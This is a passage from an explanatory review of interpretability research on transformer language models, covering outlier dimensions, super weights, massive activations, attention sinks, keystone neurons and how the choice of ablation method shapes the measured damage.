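| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third row supports the frequency account, since flattening the distribution of tokens cut the damage from 12.7 points to 2.4. The second row is hard to reconcile with that account, because the damage rose to 31.8 points even though the text had about a tenth as many separators. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this network relied more on its one important outlier dimension because removing the second no longer did harm. They also acknowledge that swapping tokens produced a worse model, which might have had less performance to lose.

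Puccetti and colleagues also found outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, where removing two of them lowered accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5% to 84.9%. This is a further difficulty for explaining outliers by token frequency, because image patches have no equivalent of very common tokens, as Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TWEO*. They also fed random noise to a trained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and still found activations above 1,000, while an untrained copy produced none on real text. The trained weights can therefore produce extreme values without meaningful input, but the experiment doesn't show how training gave them that property, so token frequencies in the training text could still be one cause.

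### Is the gap circular?

Kovaleva and colleagues chose BERT's outlier dimensions by their weights alone. Removing them might have done nothing, so the gap is a real finding. Their other cases are less clear. They loosened the rule for two models, lowering the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa and to a third of the layers for BERT-large. For four other models, including ELECTRA and XLNet, they removed each dimension in turn to find the most damaging ones, then reported the loss after removing those. Choosing dimensions by the damage their removal causes makes a gap almost inevitable.

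Puccetti and colleagues define outlier dimensions partly by how much removing them hurts accuracy. An outlier dimension must have unusually large weights across layers, and removing it must hurt accuracy on MNLI, a representative task, at least five times as much as removing other dimensions. They added the second condition because removing some dimensions with large enough weights did little harm.

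That definition guarantees that removing an outlier dimension hurts MNLI accuracy more than removing a random one. The size of the gap is still informative because the threshold is very low. Removing a random dimension left BERT-base's MNLI accuracy at 84.5%, unchanged to the first decimal, so five times the random damage is still close to zero. Removing dimension 308 lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and removing dimension 381 lowered it by 11.3. The definition also leaves open how much removing outlier dimensions hurts tasks other than MNLI.

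The definition of an outlier excludes large dimensions that can be removed without harm, so it hides how common they are. These dimensions are counterexamples to the claim that large dimensions matter.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, avoided this problem by selecting on activations alone. They called a dimension an outlier if its median value over 50,000 passages was among the most extreme 1% of values in a model's last layer. Each of the eight language models they tested had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. They set these dimensions to zero and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

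In six of the eight models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by between 4.7 and 19.2 percentage points, while removing random dimensions never changed it by more than 0.1 points. In Gemma-9B accuracy fell only from 48.4% to 48.0%, and in OPT-13B from 42.7% to 42.5%. The drop in OPT-13B was small even though its four outlier dimensions were the most extreme of all, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean. Their contributions to the token they seemed to favor added up to almost nothing.

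Most of these models predicted common tokens *less* often without their outlier dimensions, whereas BERT had predicted them more often. Macocco and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of model and the selection rule. Whatever the reason, components that are called outlier dimensions because of how they look can have opposite effects on the output.

### Models trained without outliers

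BERT's dependence on two dimensions might suggest that transformers need something like them. Their position, at least, is arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues found the outliers at different positions in two published copies of BERT-base. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. The versions had none of their three largest dimensions in common. (They studied massive activations, hidden-state values that are extreme at only a few tokens.)

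Training can also avoid large values altogether. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) note that the proportions in an attention head must sum to one, so a head can't switch off. It can come close by putting nearly all its attention on an uninformative token whose value vector is small. Pushing the other proportions towards zero takes very large inputs, and they argue that training produces extreme hidden-state values to supply them.

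They therefore trained BERT-base with an attention function that can output exact zeros. The largest activation fell from 735 to about 21, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.39. This is evidence about large activations, not directly about LayerNorm weights. In the standard BERT-base, the dimension with the highest count of extreme values was 180, not 308 or 381.

The same change made a small OPT model worse, raising its perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, found that the change can lower performance more generally and that a corrected version restores it.

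Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prevented outliers at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They changed the training algorithm, added a layer that spreads large values across dimensions, and gave each normalization step a single scaling factor for all dimensions, so no dimension can be an outlier by Kovaleva and colleagues' rule. After 100 billion tokens, their 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for a conventionally trained one, and had a perplexity of 11.2, compared with 11.4. The outliers were still absent in a run of a trillion tokens.

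Other methods gave similar results. Liang and colleagues added a penalty on large activations to the training loss of GPT-2 models, and perplexity in the smallest model fell from 20.04 to 18.68. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* describes changes to the architecture and training algorithm that greatly reduced outliers in models of up to 7 billion parameters without slowing training.

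So a transformer can perform as well without outlier dimensions, but they may still have a function in the models that have them. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that outlier dimensions control the scale of the other dimensions. Suppose a hidden state has 100 dimensions, all with the value 1, and a normalization step divides each by the root mean square, which is also 1. If one value rises to 100, the root mean square becomes about 10, and normalization shrinks the other 99 values to about a tenth.

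Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model whose largest activations reached about 6,000. When they capped activations at 100 during training, training failed. When they instead added gates, small modules that let the model rescale its values directly, the largest activation fell to about 430 and the final loss improved from 1.964 to 1.951. The model had to rescale its values somehow, and large activations were only one way to do it.

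Qiu and colleagues also found that after the outlier dimension has affected the scale of the others, normalization nearly erases its own value, multiplying it by as little as 0.004, while most dimensions have a factor near 1. Removing the dimension from such a model would do damage mainly by changing the scale of all the others, and little information from the dimension itself would be lost. Qiu and colleagues did not study BERT, whose normalization works somewhat differently, so this is only a possibility for dimensions 308 and 381. But it would fit both of Kovaleva and colleagues' main results, since a sudden change of scale would break a finished network, while fine-tuning could adjust the other weights to it.

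## Why can a few weights or neurons bring down a whole language model?

Removing BERT's two outlier dimensions meant setting 48 weights to zero, but in some larger models, removing a single weight is enough to cause extreme damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B, and the model could no longer write a sensible sentence. They called it the super weight. Researchers have since traced most of the path from such a weight to the model's output, so it is a good case for studying what extreme damage reveals about a component's role.

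### From one weight to a massive activation

Super weights sit in the last matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer. Llama-7B has one in its third layer, which multiplies the value of one neuron and adds the result to one hidden-state dimension. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and they found at most six in any one model.

The MLPs in these models have one more matrix than the kind described earlier. They multiply the hidden state by each of two matrices separately, pass one result through the nonlinear function, and then multiply the two results together entry by entry. The third matrix returns the product to the hidden state's length. If both of the first two matrices respond strongly to the same input value x, the product of their results grows with x², so doubling x quadruples the output.

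*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows this process in LLaMA-3.2-1B using short strings of random tokens. In one example, the first token's input to the second layer's MLP had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and less than 2 in every other dimension. That one value was enough to trigger a massive activation, which in this model can reach about 400. The paper also proves that as one input value x grows, the MLP's output approaches x² times a fixed mixture of the columns of its last weight matrix. For dimension 894, a single column makes up almost the whole mixture, so the output has nearly the same shape whatever the other inputs are.

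As a control, they also filled the MLP's input with random numbers and moved the largest into dimension 894, which produced a massive activation. Moving it into dimension 0 or 1,742 instead did not. Since only the position differed, the size of the input alone cannot explain the result.

A super weight sits in the last matrix of an MLP block, where each output value is a sum of neuron values times weights. When a neuron's value and its weight are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum. Llama-7B's super weight is not the model's largest weight, but the product of that weight and its input is exceptionally large. This fits the rule from pruning that a weight's contribution predicts the damage from removing it better than its magnitude does.

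Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described the resulting values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They called an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a short sentence qualified, and the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3 can exceed the limit of a common 16-bit number format, which is about 65,500.

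### From a massive activation to an attention sink

A massive activation persists because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the middle layers' contributions to the affected dimensions are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. Near the end of the network, one or a few modules cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers introduces the massive activations and the 31st removes them.

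They appear at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, whatever that token is. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or line break, and some models have them at words with little content, such as "and" or "of". Wang et al. (2025) found in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* that the first token and later tokens acquire them in slightly different ways.

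Normalization then turns the first token into almost the same vector for every text. The two massive activations at LLaMA2-7B's first token average 2,557 and −1,507, and the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so the root mean square is about √((2,557² + 1,507²)/4,096) ≈ 46. Dividing by 46 gives about 55 and −32 in the two large dimensions but shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to about 0.004, which leaves hardly anything specific to the token.

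Since this vector is nearly constant, so is the key that each attention head computes from it. Training can then adjust the queries so that most tokens match that key. The result is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little content. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from the third layer of LLaMA2-7B onwards, attention was concentrated on the two tokens with massive activations. These tokens also contributed almost the same vector to every other token, so they acted like a constant added to the attention module's output. (Massive activations are different from the massive values that other researchers have found in queries and keys, which a later section covers.)

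A sink is useful because a head that cannot switch off can attend to a token whose contribution never changes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks also let a model adjust how much each head contributes, and that they bias some heads towards nearby words.

### What removing the super weight does

Yu and colleagues compared three changes to Llama-7B. The accuracies are averages over seven tasks, mostly multiple choice.

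| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The 7,000 other weights include some larger than the super weight, so this is a much stricter control than 7,000 random weights, and it rules out weight magnitude as the explanation. The super weight's effect could still come from the size of its contribution. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of the last MLP matrix, so no other weight in the layer is likely to contribute a comparable amount.

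The last row of the table shows the result of a test of whether the damage comes from losing the massive activation. Yu and colleagues put the activation back where it first appears and recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They concluded that the massive activation explains only part of the super weight's importance, which makes sense because the weight affects the same dimension at every token. The true recovery may be lower. On two of the seven tasks, the restored model's reported accuracy equals the intact model's to the last digit, which is odd because the restored model has a perplexity of 721. Without those two tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

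Removing the super weight also makes Llama-7B predict common function words and punctuation more often. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords. Removing a super weight does make stopwords more likely, but this is weak evidence that suppressing them is the weight's function. A model that can no longer use the context will do best by predicting words that are common overall, so many kinds of severe damage could produce the same shift.

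### Super weights are not simply the largest weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in ten models. They used locations identified by Yu and colleagues' method for five models and picked the two largest weights for the rest.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Perplexity, before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy, before and after |
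|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | activation spikes | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | activation spikes | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | activation spikes | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | activation spikes | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | activation spikes | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | largest weights | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
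| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | largest weights | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

The three models missing from the table (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B-it) also showed no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B works without its largest weights, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83).

Subramanian and colleagues found that pruning the largest weights did no damage in five models. This shows only that those weights are not super weights. It doesn't support their claim that pruning super weights damages only some language models, because they never looked for activation spikes in those five. Mao and colleagues traced a massive activation in Llama-3.2-1B to nearly a single column of one matrix, so that model may well have a super weight that a search by size missed.

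OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, more than OLMo-1B's 3,663-fold rise, but it still answered 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test measures the model's perplexity on each of four given answers and takes the lowest as its choice. The model can therefore choose correctly if the right answer is less improbable than the wrong ones, even when it can no longer write fluent text. Much of what OLMo-7B needs to answer these questions must have survived the deletion.

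The model may also be able to compensate for losing the super weight. The blog post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

### Training only the important weights

Although super weights matter so much to a model, training them alone can make it worse at the task it is being taught. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest. Accuracy fell to about 25% in both OLMo models, and including the neighboring weights did not help. By contrast, training 4,096 random positions in the same type of matrix raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, in a single run.

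They conclude that super weights cannot be trained in isolation, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which weights they trained. In the methods section they report choosing weights by magnitude, while in the discussion of limitations they report using locations with activation spikes. At most a few of the 8,192 weights can have been super weights in the original sense, because only 58 positions in OLMo-1B produced a top activation spike across 1,000 texts.

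The random control also isn't matched for the size of the disturbance. Training used the same learning rate for both sets of weights, but changing a weight by δ changes its output by δ times its input, so a step that is harmless elsewhere can be destructive where the input is very large. Subramanian and colleagues similarly suggest that large activations lead to large, uncontrolled updates. Using a smaller learning rate for the selected weights would help test this explanation.

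### Replacing a massive activation with a constant

Deleting a super weight shows that the network needs a massive activation, but not what the activation contributes. To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues took two models and replaced the massive activations, at the layer where they first appear, with either zero or their average over 100 other texts.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
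|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| | set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the targeted activations to zero did great harm, while setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did none, so the ablation gap was very large. Replacing the targeted activations with their means instead did almost no damage.

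The formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit shows how both results can be true. It multiplies the Celsius temperature by 1.8 and adds 32. Replacing the 32 with zero makes every answer wrong. But the 32 is the same on hot and cold days, so all the information about the temperature comes from the other term.

An activation on input x is the sum a(x) = m + e(x), where m is its average and e(x) is the deviation from that average. Only e(x) differs between inputs, so only e(x) can carry information about them. Mean ablation removes e(x) and keeps m. If the outputs stay the same, later layers didn't depend on e(x), at least on the texts tested. Zero ablation also removes m, which was present while the later weights were trained.

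This result means the massive activations can't be storing a fact about the current sentence or passing on the result of a calculation, because a constant can't do either. They can still be essential to how the network computes, since they keep the attention sink in place.

The test doesn't rule out that the position of the massive activations matters in LLaMA2-7B. Their position depends partly on the text, since one pair appears at the first period or line break, and replacing their values with an average doesn't remove whatever information that position carries. This isn't an issue in LLaMA2-13B, where they always appear at the first token.

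Sun, Chen and colleagues also added a trained key and value to every attention head in a small GPT-2 model, which gave each head a constant to attend to without using one of the tokens. The model performed as well as a standard one and developed no massive activations.

### Why training produces massive activations

In a trained model, attention sinks appear in the layers after massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sinks to the one layer where the first token's values suddenly grow. During training, the sinks may instead influence the massive activations.

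Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, analyze how gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights, travel backwards through attention. If token t gives a share a_t of its attention to the first token, the gradient for the first token's value vector is the sum of a_t·g_t over all tokens, where g_t is the gradient arriving at token t. If 1,000 tokens each give the first token half their attention and their gradients are equal, it receives 500 times the gradient arriving at any one of them. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

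During backpropagation, normalization divides the gradient by roughly the root mean square of the hidden state, so a token with very large values passes back a much smaller gradient. On this account, massive activations develop because they protect training from the concentrated gradients that attention sinks create. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this by adding another way to reduce those gradients. As they had predicted, the massive activations shrank and the sinks remained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding learned gates to attention in Pythia-410M reduced the sinks, the concentrated gradients and the massive activations together.

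Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing the normalization could also remove massive activations while keeping sinks, and that either massive activations or sinks could be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that removing sinks completely lowered performance, but moderately weakening them improved it. These results are compatible if sinks do something useful that a differently designed model can do another way.

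McClendon and colleagues tested whether the dimension with the largest value, the massive activation, is special, and found that it differed from other dimensions mostly in size. When they altered it in a small model and continued training, training pushed it back towards its earlier value more strongly than it did a random dimension. They then enlarged the hidden state by the same overall amount in two ways, scaling up either the largest dimension alone or the 16 largest together. Training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other, but only about 20% for a small random dimension. They could make this comparison because their lightly trained model had other dimensions of similar size, which fully trained models often lack.

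### Keystone neurons

Massive activations are constants that a network needs. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, describe small sets of neurons that seem to be different, because replacing them with constants also destroys performance. They call them keystone neurons. (The paper counts every row or column of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron, which gives Llama-3.1-8B about 1.2 million.)

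To find them, Ji and colleagues gave a model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a question in another language. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. They then zeroed increasing fractions of this ranked list to find a small set whose removal made the model fail. Collapse was expected because they were searching for a set that causes it, but the number of neurons needed was surprisingly small.

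They tested the models on MMLU (four-option multiple-choice questions), Math500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming). The high-norm neurons in the table are those with the largest weights.

| Model | Neurons removed | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
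| | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.8 |
| | 90 high-norm | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 75.7% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 63.2% | 12.4 |
| | 1,077 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18,824 |
| | 1,077 random | 74.5% | 68.8% | 84.0% | 62.7% | 13.8 |
| | 1,077 high-norm | 45.2% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 82.1% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 15.7 |
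| | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 85.6% | 65.1% | 17.2 |

When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with different prompts, the sets usually overlapped by more than 80%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had to remove about 144,000 random neurons, or 10% of the total, before all four scores reached zero, so these 90 neurons are clearly not a typical set.

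It is less clear that keystone neurons differ from other highly active neurons. Removing high-norm neurons did much more damage than removing random ones, especially in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it lowered the Math500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. Ji and colleagues selected keystone neurons by activity, so the closest control would be other neurons of similar activity in the same layers, but they don't report one.

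### How to read a score of zero

Ji and colleagues call keystone neurons a "capability backbone" and say that a model loses all its capabilities without them. The MMLU scores support a narrower conclusion. A model that knew nothing and guessed randomly among the four options would score about 25%. On a test of just 100 questions, its chance of getting every one wrong would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

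A score on a test where the model writes its own answer is the product of two fractions:

score = (share of responses with a readable answer) × (share of those answers that are correct)

The MMLU prompts that Ji and colleagues print tell the model to write its answer strictly in a one-line format. A model that knows nothing but follows the format would still score about 0.25 by guessing among the four options. A score of zero therefore almost certainly means that the model stopped giving answers in that format, for example because it forgot the format or repeated a word forever. The score doesn't show whether the model could still have identified the right options.

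Removing enough neurons at random also brings down the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3% of all neurons at random lowered MMLU accuracy to 21.4%, removing 7% lowered it to 4.4%, and removing 10% lowered it to zero. MMLU questions have four options, so if the readable answers at 7% removal were pure guesses, only about 18% of responses contained a readable answer.

Tests in which a model ranks given options always produce an answer, so even a damaged model wouldn't normally score zero. Without its super weight, Llama-7B scored 19.8% on the four-option ARC-Challenge, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. This can happen if the damaged model consistently favors a kind of option, such as short ones, that is wrong more often. Testing models without keystone neurons this way would show how much they can still do, as it did for OLMo-7B.

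Perplexity gives some indication of how much capability remains after ablation. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four tests, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. A model that predicts ordinary text this well has not lost all its capabilities. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored zero on all four tests, but its perplexity was 18,824. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, these scores don't distinguish a model that can barely predict text from one that mostly can.

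In the random control for Qwen3-8B, removing 126 random neurons lowered the Math500 score by 30 points but did not lower the MMLU score. This may be because long solutions are easier to disrupt. If a solution takes 100 steps and each step has a 0.4% chance of going wrong after the removal, only about 67% of solutions succeed. The ablation gap on Math500 is still about 64 points, but a test whose score falls 30 points when random neurons are removed is a poor measure of whether mathematical ability depends on particular neurons.

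The same floor affects the constant-replacement test. Ji and colleagues replaced the keystone neurons' values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average over a response, or with their value at the first generated token, and all four scores again fell to zero. They conclude that the model needs the neurons' exact values at each token. They may be right, and that would distinguish these neurons from massive activations. But they report no perplexity for this test, so the replacement might have been much less harmful than zeroing.

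Ji and colleagues also took their constants from generated text, while Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged each massive activation over the positions where it occurs. If some keystone neurons help create the massive activation at the start of the prompt, and Ji and colleagues replaced the neurons' values there too, an average from ordinary tokens would erase that activation. The model would then collapse even if the neurons' values at other tokens carried no information.

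Ji and colleagues also cite a training experiment as evidence for a backbone. Training only the keystone neurons on mathematics problems raised the Math500 score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 23.6% to 29.8%, while training all the weights raised it to 25.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only the keystone neurons raised the score from 49.6% to 51.2%, while training all the weights lowered it to 31.4%. Ji and colleagues did not train an equal number of random neurons. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, training random weights also improved the model, so an improvement from training a small set doesn't show that the set is special.

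## Can the method of removal create or hide the damage?

The damage from an ablation depends partly on the value that replaces the component and on how the rest of the network responds. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting them to their average did no harm. A bad replacement value can make a component seem more important than it is. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later parts of the network can make up for its loss.

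### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm. Replacing a component's value A(x) deletes the information it carried about the input x. The new value can also pass false information to later layers, which they call spoofing. In their main test case, indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small has to supply the name "John" at the end of a sentence about Mary giving John an apple. Suppose a head's output marks John as the answer, and resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output for a sentence about Anna. Later layers then lose "John" and also receive "Anna". The new value may also conflict with the values of other components, in a combination that never occurred in training, and the network can respond erratically.

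To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson set the component to the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. The constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the intact network's prediction on a task input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A set to a, L measures the difference between the two predictions, and E averages over inputs. In practice, a starts at the component's average value and is adjusted step by step to lower the loss.

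Optimal ablation can never do more damage than the other three methods. Zero and the average are both constants, and a* is by definition the best constant. Resample ablation draws its values without regard to the current input, so its loss is the average of g(a) over those values, where g(a) is the average loss with the component fixed at a. That average cannot be lower than the minimum of g(a). For example, if a component takes three values equally often, with losses of 2, 3 and 7, resampling gives a loss of 4 and the best constant gives 2 or less. All four methods remove everything the component conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

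For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information. The method also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which takes each component's value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

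Optimal ablation can also understate what a component does. The constant is fitted to the task, so it can supply anything that stays the same across the task's inputs. If every answer in a test were "yes", the constant could provide the "yes", and the component that normally produces it would seem to contribute nothing. As with mean ablation, low damage doesn't show the network could do without the component's output.

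### Why large components are affected most

Suppose a component's value is simply added to the output, and damage is the average squared change in that output. Replacing the component with a constant c then does damage equal to

variance of A + (average of A − c)²

The constant that replaces a component's output with the least expected squared error is the output's average, which leaves an error equal to the variance. Zero ablation adds the square of the average to that error. Resample ablation gives an error of twice the variance, because the original and the replacement both vary.

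| Component | Average | Variance | Damage from mean ablation | Damage from resample ablation | Damage from zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Large | 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2,501 |

The two components vary equally, and mean ablation shows no gap between them. Zero ablation produces a gap of about 2,500, all of it from the constant part of the large component. Real networks are not this simple, and the best constant replacement may not be the average. But a larger displacement is also more likely to push later layers outside the range they were trained on. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) similarly suggests that each neuron has a default value, and that replacements further from it add more noise.

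*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this explanation. The paper correlated the damage from zero ablation with the damage from mean ablation across grammatical tests. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose units had averages very near zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero.

Random sets undergo the same kind of replacement as the targeted set, but subtracting their damage removes only the shock that both sets share. Eswar and colleagues argue that any general shock from zeroing rows cancels when they compare two sets of equal size, but zeroing can damage sets of equal size by very different amounts. In the table, it adds 2,500 units of damage for the large component and 0.25 for the ordinary one, so almost all of the added damage stays in the gap.

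The damage from random removal also depends heavily on the method. Intact, the language model Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Pochinkov and colleagues then replaced the values of a random half of its attention neurons. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they used each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with its average and 48.0% with zero. With values taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The same random removal can therefore lower accuracy by 9 points or by 42, which would greatly change any ratio of targeted to random damage.

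### Zero as a strong push towards the wrong answer

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version with the opposite answer. For a component that helps with the answer, a dose of +1 is its value on the current statement, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which favors neither answer.

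Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version, so each lies 1 away from the midpoint of 5. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 5 below the midpoint, a dose of −5. This pushes towards "false" five times as strongly as the false statement would, rather than removing the neuron's evidence. When the statement is false, the same push is towards the right answer.

Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair. If the average over all statements is 5.5, the dose for the pair above is +0.5. For a pair with values of 5.1 and 4.9, the dose is +5. The strength of the intervention on each input therefore depends on the data as well as on the method the researcher chooses.

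### When the methods disagree

In a small experiment posted online in 2026, a hobbyist looked for the attention head responsible for one sparse autoencoder feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The feature was active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. The table shows how much the feature's activation changed when the hobbyist ablated each of four heads in the same layer.

| Head | Set to zero | Set to its average |
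|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it makes the feature stronger. The experimenter had drafted an account of head 3's role before trying mean ablation. This reversal occurred for one feature in one layer, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

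*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that mean ablation almost eliminated the gap between two sets of heads, one from a model trained for reasoning and the other from its base model. Replacing either set with averages lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper uses zero ablation for its main results to test the effect of switching the heads off completely. That is a legitimate test, but any larger gap under zero ablation must depend on the heads' average outputs. The paper accordingly claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

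The two methods often give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, lowered the score by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, so the use of zeros cannot explain most of the gap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also found that their results for attention heads and whole MLPs held under both methods.

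Zero ablation can hide damage as well as create it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests whether a small set of components can reproduce the model's prediction when everything else is replaced. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. Many of the replaced components normally make the predicted token less likely. Zeroing them removes that effect, so the small set appears to do more by itself than it can.

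### What a damage curve adds

The Gemma experimenter also removed the features most strongly associated with repetition and measured how often the model still copied a repeated token correctly. Removing the top 50 lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than 1. The first drop is more than ten times the second, but that doesn't show whether few or many features matter.

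| Top features removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss per added feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

The top five features account for only about a quarter of the total loss, so the ability doesn't depend on a handful of them. Removing the last 25 adds almost nothing to the loss. If removing the top five alone had caused a 10-point loss, the result at 50 could have been the same. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since retraining the autoencoder from two other random starting points gave losses of 18.8 and 12.2 points for the top 50.

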